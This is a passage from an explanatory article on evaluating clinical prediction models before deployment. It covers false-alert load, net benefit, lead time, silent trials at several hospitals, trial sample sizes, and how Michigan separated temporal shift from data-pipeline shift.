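Wong and colleagues studied Epic's updated model at four health systems and simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those remaining were still false. Without silencing, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

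When Tuttle and colleagues applied the same eight-hour rule at Tufts, the AUROC of the hourly predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alerts silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. The drop may exaggerate the harm, because the earlier alert had already given staff a reason to check the patient.

### Alert load on stored and live data

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares stored-data and live results for a model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that predicts emergencies in pediatric intensive care, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. The team chose a threshold that had caught 80% of emergencies in stored data, then ran the model for 90 days in early 2026 without showing clinicians the alerts. The model scored every patient every 30 minutes and issued no new alerts for 12 hours after each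 one.

| Measure | Stored data, 2021–2022 | Live data, January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies with an alert beforehand | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Admissions with a correct alert, as a share of those with any alert | 11% | 12% |

The alert load matched the estimate almost exactly. Sensitivity was lower, but with only 99 emergencies its 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 81%, so the drop could be due to chance. The live test was also stricter because it ignored alerts in the last hour before an emergency, while the stored-data study, *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, counted any alert in the 24 hours before one.

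The 12% describes admissions. Only 4% of individual alerts were correct, or one in 25, and individual alerts are what a nurse responds to.

The 0.21 is also an average of the rates for each admission, so a two-day stay counts as much as a two-month one. If one patient stays one day with no alerts and another stays nine days with nine alerts, the average rate is 0.5 alerts per day, although staff handled nine alerts in ten patient-days, or 0.9 per day. Total alerts divided by total patient-days is the better figure for planning staff time.

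The hospital had a simpler, rule-based warning tool, which caught 39% of emergencies with 0.12 alerts per patient-day. When Tweedy and colleagues raised the new model's threshold to match that alert rate, the model caught 61%. A unit choosing between two tools can learn more by comparing their sensitivities at the same alert rate than at different ones.

### Weighing true alerts against false ones

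Net benefit combines true and false alerts in one number:

Net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold, the lowest predicted risk at which clinicians would act. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the threshold also reflects how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine, so a false positive is given one ninth the weight of a true positive.

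Van Calster and colleagues calculate net benefit for the ovarian cancer model in 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model correctly recommended advanced surgery for 414 women and unnecessarily for 164. At this threshold, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the model's net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44. Operating on everyone would give 434/894 − (460/894)/9, or 0.43, and operating on nobody gives 0. Compared with operating on everyone, the model misses 20 cancers but avoids 296 unnecessary operations, about 15 for each missed cancer, which is more than the nine needed to offset it.

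Suppose clinicians in the 500-bed hospital would accept 19 unnecessary reviews to find one case, which corresponds to a threshold of 5%. Each false alert then cancels 1/19 of a true one. Reviewing all 54 flagged patients is worth 4.0 − 49.5/19, or 1.4 true alerts a day. Flagging 20 is worth 3.1 − 17/19, or 2.2, even though it finds fewer cases. Dividing by 500 gives net benefits of 0.0028 and 0.0044.

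The net benefit of 1.4 assumes that staff review all 54 patients. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) define a "realized net benefit" that accounts for limits such as having only three free intensive care beds. If staff review only 20 of the 54 patients, in no particular order, the net benefit falls to 1.5 − 18.5/19, or about 0.5.

Van Calster and colleagues want the alert threshold to be chosen for medical reasons. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, instead chose the threshold that would produce the desired number of alerts. It also counted only the benefit the model added to usual care, since clinicians refer some patients without an alert. Calculating both thresholds is useful because the difference between them shows what patients lose because of a staff shortage.

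The same reasoning can settle a choice between a model that raises fewer false alarms and one that catches more events. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live test on 2,625 patients, with 86 deterioration events. The model's lower-level alert caught 20% of events with a PPV of 45%. At a cut-off of 7, NEWS2, a British score that nurses calculate from vital signs, caught 38% with a PPV of 16%.

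If both percentages count events and alerts in the same way, the model raised about 38 alerts and NEWS2 about 204. NEWS2 caught about 15 more events but raised about 150 more false alerts. A hospital should therefore prefer NEWS2 to the model only if it would accept more than about ten false alerts to catch one more event.

### How much warning remains

A stored-data test usually measures lead time from the alert to the event, but the staff have less time than that. In this invented example, the decisive input is a blood test:

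- 06:00: a nurse draws the blood.
- 07:10: the laboratory files the result.
- 07:30: the model runs.
- 07:38: the score appears.
- 08:10: a nurse reaches the patient.
- 10:00: the patient deteriorates.

A test that gives the model the result at 06:00 reports four hours of warning, but the nurse has one hour and 50 minutes.

Tweedy and colleagues timed their own system, which runs every 30 minutes. The median run took 8 minutes from requesting the data to saving the scores. 98% of runs finished within 15 minutes, and only 18 took longer than 30 minutes. A new result waits 15 minutes on average for the next run, so the typical delay is about 23 minutes.

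That delay hardly matters when the median warning time is 15 hours, as it was in Philadelphia. But some of those long warnings were for patients whose risk was high for days, with an alert almost every 12 hours, so staff may have learned little from them about when the emergency would happen.

Delays matter more when warnings are shorter. Among the septic patients whom Epic's model flagged at Tufts, the median warning time was two hours, and a quarter had 45 minutes or less. If staff need an hour to respond, the alert came too late for at least a quarter of these patients. In the surgery study, the median warning time was six minutes, so if the model took eight minutes to run, at least half of the warnings would come after the patient's blood pressure had fallen.

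To account for this, a team can measure its delays on the live feed, add them to the time of each alert in the stored data, and count an alert as correct only if enough time remains to act. Tweedy and colleagues set the minimum at one hour.

### Counting missing predictions as misses

A model can't flag anyone while it is down. If its sensitivity is 80% while running and it runs 97% of the time, it catches 77.6% of events (0.80 × 0.97), assuming that events are spread evenly over time and that it misses every event during an outage.

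Both assumptions can be wrong. Downtime of 3% is about 22 hours in a 30-day month, and if 6% of the month's events fall within those hours, sensitivity drops to 75.2%. But a model that usually gives half a day's warning may still flag a patient before or after a two-hour outage, so several short outages could reduce sensitivity less than a single long one. The most realistic test removes the stored predictions for the times when the live system was down.

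A system can keep producing scores after some failures. When a request for data failed in Philadelphia, the software used the most recent values it had saved. This is a sensible fallback, but the system can appear to be working normally while scoring patients on old data. A team should record the age of the inputs and treat a score as missing if they are older than an agreed limit.

Sensitivity should also include patients who never receive a usable score. Wong and colleagues excluded septic patients who lacked an early blood count. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%, and at the other three health systems to between 48% and 54%. Tuttle and colleagues left out 122 stays in which the first score came only at the onset of sepsis or the scores stopped more than an hour before it. Including them would lower sensitivity at Tufts from 62% to 56%.

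The share of septic patients that the alerts catch may be low partly because some patients already had sepsis when scoring began, and no model could have warned staff about them. The hospital can still expect the alerts to catch only that share, so a report should give it alongside the usual figure.

### Should AUROC be the main result?

In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (2015), Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues argue that AUROC, also called the C-statistic, is not useful for evaluating a warning score before launch because deterioration occurs only about 0.02 times per patient-day. They call for at least two other measures, including sensitivity.

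Van Calster and colleagues, who defend AUROC as a measure of ranking, concede that no AUROC value, however high, guarantees that a model is useful. The measures and plots they consider essential are AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The version published in December 2025, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, keeps the same list.

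AUPRC is a popular substitute for AUROC when outcomes are rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that it ignores patients whom the model correctly doesn't flag. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC isn't generally better for comparing models when outcomes are rare. It can also favor improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common, which could widen disparities between groups.

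Another option is to measure only the part of the curve that a hospital would use. Van Calster and colleagues reject this when it means setting a minimum sensitivity or specificity, because the right minimum depends on prevalence and the consequences of errors. This objection applies less to the measure from Ratigan and colleagues, which includes those consequences and takes its limits from the staff.

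Neither side claims that AUROC alone can justify switching a model on, so they mostly disagree about which result to report first. AUROC is reasonable for comparing one model across hospitals with different case rates. A hospital deciding whether to turn on alerts should put sensitivity and false alerts at its own capacity first, because the simulation by Chan and colleagues suggests that the model with the higher AUROC could find fewer patients.

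## Running the model silently on live data

Every correction to a stored-data test, whether for late entries, rejected images or short staffing, depends on an estimate of how the live system will behave. In a silent trial, a team measures that behavior directly by running the model on new patients and hiding its output from clinicians. The live results from Philadelphia and San Diego came from silent trials.

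### The procedure

1. Freeze the model, the code that prepares its inputs and the alert threshold.
2. Connect the model to the live feed, on the schedule it will keep after launch.
3. Log every prediction with its time, the exact inputs and their ages, and log every run that fails.
4. Hide the output from everyone who treats the patients or judges whether they had the outcome.
5. Wait until the outcomes have occurred and the record has stopped changing.
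6. Analyze the results by a plan written before the first prediction. The plan names the main measure, the patients who count and the results that would justify going ahead.

The criteria in step 6 need numbers. In the invented 500-bed hospital, where staff can review 20 patients a day, the team might go ahead if the model raises no more than 20 alerts a day, produces a usable score for 95% of patients and catches at least half of the cases. The team should apply the last criterion to the lower end of the confidence interval, because a model that catches 52% of a few dozen cases could have a much lower true rate. The plan should also specify which results would lead to a repair and a second trial, and which would end the project.

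*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) lists other checks for the silent phase, including calibration, delays, missing data, results in subgroups, and how often the live data include types of patients the model was not built for.

The team must also decide whether anyone will read the scores as they come in. A researcher who sees an alarming score for an untreated patient has to choose between protecting the trial and warning the ward. The simpler option is to leave individual scores unread until the patients are discharged and have software check in the meantime that the system is running.

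### A model that failed its first silent trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of an infant's swollen kidney to predict whether the child will need surgery to relieve a blockage. On stored images, its AUROC was 0.90. The clinical experts wanted a sensitivity of 90% because missing a blockage is especially harmful, so the team set the threshold to match before the trial. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit.

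On 523 new kidney scans, the model's AUROC was 0.50. At the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the stored data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the stored images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, a format that does not discard detail. Saving the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.84.

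Performance at the model's threshold had not recovered as well as the AUROC. Specificity was 26%, compared with 69% on the stored images, so the model still flagged about three in four kidneys that had no blockage. The AUROC alone would not have shown this, which is why step 1 freezes the threshold along with the model.

Once the team had used the trial data to find the fault, those data could no longer fairly test the model. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.92, the sensitivity 99% and the specificity 52%. These figures are less precise than the number of scans suggests, because only 28 of the children had a blocked kidney and the team treated repeated scans of the same child as independent.

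### How long a trial has to run

Suppose a complication affects 0.7% of admissions, about the same rate as the bowel infection that the Michigan model predicts. To include 100 cases, a trial needs 100/0.007, or about 14,300 admissions. A hospital with 27,000 admissions a year would need a little over six months, plus time for the last outcomes to become known. A trial that started in April would end without testing the model in winter.

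The figure of 100 is a rule of thumb. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from one large dataset. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) cites a stricter suggestion of more than 250. At an event rate of 0.7%, this hospital would need almost 13 months to collect 200 events and 16 months to collect 250.

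Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept such rules only as a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, because precision also depends on factors such as the spread of the model's predictions. To show the effect of a small sample, they simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

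Another way to choose the sample size starts from the precision the team needs. The team writes down the values it expects, including the outcome rate, the AUROC and the spread of predictions. For each measure, it chooses the widest 95% confidence interval it could accept, then calculates how many patients would give an interval that narrow. The largest of these numbers is the sample size.

Riley and colleagues calculate how many patients are needed to validate a model that predicts deterioration in people hospitalized with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC to within about 0.05 takes 347 patients, and estimating the ratio of observed to expected events takes 423. The calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough, takes 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. The study therefore needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% will have missing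 data. Narrowing the target confidence interval for the slope by a third would raise the number to 2,137 but make the calibration curve only slightly more precise, so they consider the extra patients hard to justify.

The table applies standard formulas to the rare complication in the hospital with 27,000 admissions a year. It assumes that the model's true AUROC is 0.80, that its true sensitivity is 60%, and that it predicts the right number of events overall.

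| Measure | 95% interval with 100 events | Target width of interval | Events needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76–0.84 | 0.10 | 76 | 5 months |
| Observed/expected events | 0.80–1.20 | 0.22 | 316 | 20 months |
| Sensitivity | 50–70% | 10 points | 369 | 23 months |

A hundred events are more than enough for the AUROC, but the other two measures require more than three times as many. The target of 0.22 comes from the covid-19 example and may be too strict here. A ratio of 1.2 would mean a true risk of 0.84% where the model predicted 0.7%, and many hospitals could accept that. Sensitivity is harder to compromise on because it determines how many patients the alerts could help. A hospital that can't wait two years can recruit a second hospital or accept a wider interval and report it.

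Running the model more often doesn't shorten the trial. Scoring 14,300 admissions every hour would generate many more predictions, but the admissions would still include only 100 events.

A team can find a broken feed much sooner than it can measure sensitivity. If a field that is 90% complete in the stored data is only 50% complete live, 200 patients are enough to show the difference. The plan can therefore allow the team to stop after two weeks, repair the feed and start again. It should not allow the team to stop early because the accuracy looks good, since early results can look good by chance.

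### The London intensive care bed study

*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, the London study whose live records lacked many of the preassessment fields, shows how a silent trial can reverse a choice between models. University College London Hospitals wanted to know a day ahead how many intensive care beds patients would need after major planned surgery at each of three sites, whose units work separately. Staff can enter a planned destination for each patient, but they did so before the day of surgery in only 51% of cases.

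The team trained two models on stored records of planned operations from May 2019 onward. The basic model used 31 routine inputs, such as age, laboratory results and the planned length of the operation. The richer model used 38, including preassessment answers and the destination chosen at booking. Both models estimated each patient's chance of going to intensive care, and the team combined these estimates to forecast how many beds each site would need.

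The stored test set contained 5,799 operations from May to December 2023. The silent trial ran for three weeks, from 26 April to 17 May 2024. Software extracted the data daily from a database that updated every 24 hours, as it would in real use, and only the research team saw the predictions. The trial covered 710 operations, and 81 of the patients went to intensive care.

The table compares the models with the hospital's existing booking records, all one day before surgery. Average precision is a version of AUPRC. The forecast error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared daily error. For example, errors of one, zero and two beds on three days would give 1.29 beds.

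| Measure | Basic model, stored | Richer model, stored | Bookings, stored | Basic model, live | Richer model, live | Bookings, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
| Average precision | 0.74 | 0.78 | – | 0.62 | 0.59 | – |
| Forecast error, site A | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Forecast error, site B | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
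| Forecast error, site C | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

On stored data, the richer model looked slightly better than the basic one, and the bookings beat both at every site. A team with only these results would probably have chosen the richer model or dropped the project. On live data, the richer model no longer did better than the basic one, and the basic model had the smallest error at sites A and C, which handle 72% of the planned surgery. The bookings remained best at site B.

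The main cause was late entry of the preassessment and booking data, which were about 90% complete in the stored records but only half complete live. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90–95% complete in both. The richer model relied on fields that were often still blank the day before surgery. The bookings' performance fell even more, because a destination entered on the morning of the operation counts in the stored record but doesn't help anyone plan beds the day before. A comparison on stored data should therefore apply the same availability rule to the existing system as to the model.

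The difference in completeness is the firmest finding from the three weeks of data, since 710 patients are plenty to tell 50% from 90%. The ranking of the two models is much less certain, because with only 81 admissions the 95% intervals for average precision overlap heavily, at 0.51 to 0.72 for the basic model and 0.48 to 0.69 for the richer one. The trial is good evidence that the richer model's extra inputs did not help, but weak evidence that the basic model is better.

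The data feed explains only part of the fall in average precision. The rate of admission to intensive care was also lower, at 11.4% of the live patients compared with 16.5% of the stored test set. If nothing else had changed, the lower rate would have reduced the basic model's average precision from 0.74 to about 0.65 and the richer model's from 0.78 to about 0.70. On that rough calculation, the basic model lost a further 0.03 and the richer model a further 0.11, as one would expect if missing preassessment data caused most of the remaining loss. The season and the mix of operations may have differed too, although both models had performed steadily across the eight months of the stored test.

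The bed forecasts are the least certain. Three weeks give at most 22 daily forecasts per site, too few for the team to calculate confidence intervals. If daily errors follow a bell curve, an error estimated from 22 days is uncertain by about 30% either way, so the model's error of 1.28 at site A could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7. That range includes the bookings' error of 1.64, though the comparison is somewhat firmer than the range suggests because both forecasts covered the same days. The difference between the two models at site A (1.28 and 1.37) could easily be due to chance.

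The study estimates that the improvement at sites A and C would mean about 100 more correctly predicted bed requirements a year. The estimate extrapolates from three weeks and wrongly treats a reduction in root mean square error as a count of avoided mistakes. Continuing the silent run for another 12 weeks would have given about 400 admissions and roughly 100 daily forecasts per site, with little extra work once the feed was running.

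The basic model was also better at predicting how many intensive care beds would be needed than which patients would need them. It identified 39% of the patients who went to intensive care, while the bookings included 61%. However, 74% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 60% of the bookings. A manager could use the model's total to question the number of booked beds, but its predictions could not replace the bookings as a list of who needs one.

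### Six months at a children's hospital

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay one to three days or more than three. It ran on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, and clinicians did not see the predictions.

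The model's accuracy was 0.88 on stored data and 0.776 on live data, though the paper's discussion gives the live figure as 0.766. In the stored test set, 73% of the children had long stays, so always predicting a long stay would have scored 0.73. The live figures imply that about 63% had long stays, but this lower share explains only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. The model did worse on both groups, correctly classifying 82% of long stays, down from 91%, and 70% of short stays, down from 79%.

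The test on stored data may have been easier in two ways. It gave the model everything recorded on the first day, but the live system made its prediction on admission. The team also dated each child's initial diagnosis codes to the first day, assuming the referring doctors had already made the diagnosis. If staff entered some codes later, the live model would not have had them.

Rigny and colleagues describe the live results as consistent with the stored-data test and call the performance robust. A hospital that had hoped for 88% might disagree, and a criterion fixed in advance can settle that kind of argument. The trial's length was a strength because, with 142 to 218 admissions a month, the team could report each month separately and check that the model was not getting steadily worse.

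### What published trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. These 75 used different names for this kind of trial, gave different reasons for running one, and varied widely in what they reported. Nearly all measured technical performance, such as AUROC, sensitivity and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in that hospital, and some did so more thoroughly than others.

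This omission is serious because an accuracy figure is unreliable if the labels used to calculate it are wrong. A team that compares alerts with billing codes may get a good AUROC but learn little about whether the patients were ill at the time. Clinicians take longer to review records, but they can check every alert and a random sample of patients who had no alert. Without that sample, the team can estimate PPV but not sensitivity, because nobody has looked for the cases the model missed.

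The review also found relatively little about how staff would use the tools or about involving the people affected. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, as saying that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful and others did the bare minimum. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed when the review came out.

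An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is writing guidelines for silent trials. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, traces the idea to the Toronto hospital that ran the kidney trial. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial "the algorithm graveyard" because it exposes models that won't work in practice. Adelaide University's *Bridging Healthcare Gaps with AI*, a paid article, says the project has 24 academic, industry and regulatory partners and expects to finish the guidelines in mid-2027, after a drafting meeting planned for early that year.

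The CANAIRI project wants silent trials to cover more than accuracy. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, write that these trials can also help a hospital choose thresholds, check data security and whether the system is practical to run, and test how it fits into staff routines. They describe assessing fairness between local patient groups and involving patients as neglected uses. The project prefers the name "translational trial", partly because "silent" sounds secretive, and its broader list of aspects to evaluate includes cybersecurity, cost, law and environmental impact.

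The kidney trial is an example of what the broader approach adds without requiring anyone to act on a prediction. Kwong and colleagues checked sensitivity by sex, ultrasound machine and area of residence, and it was at least 95% in every group for which they could calculate it. They timed the software, which took less than a minute per prediction. They also surveyed 44 families, 68% of whom supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace contact with the doctor.

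McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory, but if the list of required checks is long, a small hospital that had to assess environmental impact as well as sensitivity might decide not to use clinical AI tools at all. Given what the 75 trials left out, the most useful minimum would be to check outputs against reviewed cases, count missing predictions and fix a threshold in advance. The scoping review can't settle whether trials should be mandatory, because it describes how teams run them and doesn't compare hospitals that ran one with hospitals that didn't.

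### What stays unknown while the results are hidden

Suppose a model in a silent trial flags 62 of 100 patients who go on to deteriorate. The timing of orders shows that doctors were already treating 40 of those 62 when the model flagged them, which leaves 22 whom an alert might have helped. A silent trial measures both numbers well because doctors see no alerts that could have prompted the orders.

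A silent run can't measure how the model affects care, because staff don't see its output. If they did, they might act on 15 of those 22 alerts or on five, and the treatment might help most of these patients or none. False alerts might lead to unnecessary antibiotics or take a nurse away from someone sicker. A doctor might also be reassured by a low score and miss a patient they would otherwise have caught.

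*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) warns against treating a prospective study as evidence of benefit when the system only ran alongside care. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) similarly notes that a silent run can suggest how a tool might help a laboratory's workflow but can't directly show that it would reduce pathologists' work or let them report sooner.

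*AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an outcome closely linked to the one that matters. For a sepsis model, that might be the number of untreated patients flagged at least an hour before their first antibiotic. The link is still an assumption, because even if earlier antibiotics save lives on average, an hour may make little difference for the patients this model finds.

Testing the assumption requires a study in which clinicians see the alerts, ideally a randomized trial. The paper on antiarrhythmic drugs puts two stages between silent validation and routine use: a small study of how clinicians respond, then a randomized comparison with usual care. Evidence from these later stages is scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18, some of them silent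 runs or laboratory work. They found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from high-income countries and much of it from radiology.

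## Tracing where the lost accuracy went

A model may do worse in a silent trial than on stored data because the patients are different or because the data it receives about them is different. The two tests usually differ in both ways, because the stored records come from an earlier year and a different database. If the patients have changed, the team can retrain the model, but if the live feed drops laboratory results, someone has to repair the feed. A wrong guess wastes time. The Toronto kidney team, for example, first looked at the children's ages and only later found that the image format had changed.

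Ötles and colleagues found a way to separate the two causes, using the University of Michigan's model for hospital-acquired infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that attacks the bowel. Their method requires extracting the same patients' data a second time, so it needs no new patients.

### Two routes into one model

The model is a logistic regression that gives every adult inpatient a new risk score each day. Its 8,070 inputs are all yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient received a certain drug or whether a laboratory value falls in the lowest fifth. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, using data from the research warehouse.

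The warehouse's delay of a day to a week is too long for a daily score, so the live feed collects data on drugs, vital signs and patient locations in under eight hours. Laboratory results and admissions reach both the warehouse and the live feed through the same interfaces, and the live feed still reads older history from the warehouse.

The model ran silently from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021 and scored 26,864 stays, 188 of them with the infection. For comparison, the team tested it on warehouse records of 25,341 stays from the same months a year earlier, 157 with the infection.

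### The second extraction

Once the live year was over, the team extracted the same 26,864 stays again, this time through the warehouse, and ran the unchanged model on them. That gave three results for one model:

- stored: 2019–20, through the warehouse;
- re-extracted: 2020–21, through the warehouse;
- live: 2020–21, through the live feed.

The stored and re-extracted data came through the same pipeline but cover different years, so differences between them reflect changes in patients or care, which the team calls temporal shift. The re-extracted and live data cover the same patients but came through different pipelines, so differences between them are due to the pipelines, which the team calls infrastructure shift.

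Performance gap = stored − live

Temporal shift = stored − re-extracted

Infrastructure shift = re-extracted − live

The two shifts add up to the gap because the re-extracted figure cancels out. The subtractions are reversed for the Brier score, where lower is better, so a positive number always means a loss.

| Measure | Stored | Re-extracted | Live | Gap | Temporal shift | Infrastructure shift |
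|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.011 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

(The published Brier gap is 0.025, from figures with more decimal places.)

The model's AUROC would have been slightly higher in the new year if its data had come through the warehouse, so the live feed lowered it by more than the whole gap. As a percentage, infrastructure would account for 145% of the loss, so plain differences are easier to read. Nearly all the worsening in Brier score came with the new year. The paper's abstract names infrastructure as the main cause, but this is true only for AUROC, as the results section acknowledges.

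Only 0.7% of the patients had the infection, so predicting 0.7% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.007, much better than the model's 0.189. The team calculated the model's Brier score from each patient's highest daily score, which is not a probability of infection. Because almost all patients were uninfected, the Brier score is close to the average squared score of uninfected patients. Its square root, a rough measure of their typical score, rose from about 0.40 in 2019–20 to about 0.43 in 2020–21 by either route.

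Higher scores mean more alerts if the threshold stays the same. Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*, report the Michigan results at a threshold based on the top 5% of earlier scores. Sensitivity fell from 21.5% on stored data to 18.9% live, specificity from 96.4% to 95.0%, and PPV from 3.6% to 2.6%. That works out to about 940 flagged stays and 34 infections caught in the stored year, and about 1,370 flagged stays and 36 infections caught in the live year. The AUROC loss of 0.011 does not show this increase in alerts. If most of the rise in scores came from differences between the two years rather than from the data feed, repairing the feed would leave most of the extra alerts, and the hospital would have to reset the threshold.

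### How firm the Michigan split is

The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data are compatible with no loss. The infrastructure shift of 0.016 was not statistically significant either.

The team calculated the interval for the gap by bootstrap. They drew patients at random with replacement and recalculated the AUROC, repeating this 1,000 times with separate draws for each dataset. Separate draws suit a comparison of two different years, but the re-extracted and live data contain the same patients, so an analyst can draw the same patients for both. A draw that lowers one AUROC then tends to lower the other, and most of the effect cancels out of the difference. The two sets of risk scores had a correlation of 0.9. If the two AUROCs were equally correlated across draws, the interval around 0.016 would shrink from roughly ±0.044 to ±0.014 and just exclude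 zero, so a paired analysis might have confirmed a small but real loss.

The temporal shift is harder to trust, because the live year fell in the covid-19 pandemic. Of the 8,070 inputs, 116 differed significantly in frequency between the two years. Many of these concerned drugs or hospital locations, and the hospital had opened new units for covid-19 patients. The model generally did better during the pandemic than before it. The team suspects that stricter precautions prevented many infections on the ward, so a larger share of cases occurred in people who were already prone to the disease and easier to identify. An ordinary year might have produced a temporal loss instead of a small gain.

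The formulas also don't divide the loss cleanly. The test on stored data identified inpatients by their patient-class codes, while the live system used the hospital census. The re-extraction kept the live system's list, so any effect of this difference counts as temporal shift, even though the live system caused it. These results also come from one model at one hospital.

### Finding the inputs responsible

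Engineers can't tell what to repair just from knowing that the feed lowered accuracy by 0.016, so the Michigan team also compared the live and re-extracted data in three ways.

The researchers first compared each patient's highest live score with the highest score from the re-extracted data. The two differed by more than 0.5 in 46 stays (0.2%). Of those 46 patients, 41 had been in the hospital on many of the days when the live system failed to run. It failed on 10 of 356 days, mostly because of a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers between mid-December and February. Missing daily scores can only lower a patient's highest score or leave it unchanged. The model was close to useless for those 46 patients, but they were too few to have much effect on an AUROC calculated on 26,864 stays.

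The team next checked whether each input had the same value in both datasets for every patient and day. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once across about 100,000 patient-days, but only 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. An input that often differs does little harm if the model gives it little weight, so a list of mismatches can't show which ones matter.

Feature swapping can show which inputs reduced the model's accuracy. The team took the live data, replaced one group of inputs with the re-extracted values for the same patients and days, and ran the model again. If the AUROC rises, the live version of that group was reducing accuracy. They did this partway through the study, on data up to 21 December 2020.

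| Inputs taken from the warehouse | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | – |
| Drugs from earlier admissions | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Diagnoses from earlier admissions | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The groups left out of the table changed the AUROC by 0.001 or less.

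The largest gain came from drug history, although one would expect that to be the most settled part of the record. The live system had to assemble each patient's last 90 days by combining older entries from the warehouse with entries from the live tables that had not yet reached it. It also had to decide which earlier visits were inpatient stays, using codes that can change later.

The 0.018 is larger than the infrastructure shift for the whole year (0.016), which is possible because the swaps cover only the first five months. The changes can't be added up to get a total because the groups contain overlapping information about a patient. If infections were spread evenly over the year, only about 90 fell in those five months, so differences of 0.005 or less could easily be chance. The outages had barely begun by 21 December, so the table gives almost no information about them.

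The team traced some of the mismatches to faults in the live software and the rest to staff continuing to edit the record. In one software fault, the record system sent identical location data down both routes, but each route converted them differently. Running the same conversion code on both would fix this. As an example of the edits, doctors often cancel or change drug orders, so the team replaced orders with records of doses given, which arrive later but rarely change.

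A model with fewer inputs has fewer that can go wrong. Tweedy and colleagues ran a 12-input version of their Philadelphia intensive care model alongside the full 550-input version. At the same alert rate, the small model caught 69% of emergencies and the full one caught 73%. That difference could be due to chance, and a hospital might accept it to have far less software to maintain.

### Hindsight that no feed can deliver

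A team can repair only some of the accuracy lost to infrastructure shift. For the woman recovering from bowel surgery, re-extracting the data months later would add the blood pressure and white cell count that nobody had entered by 06:00. Her score would probably rise, and better software would not have closed that difference.

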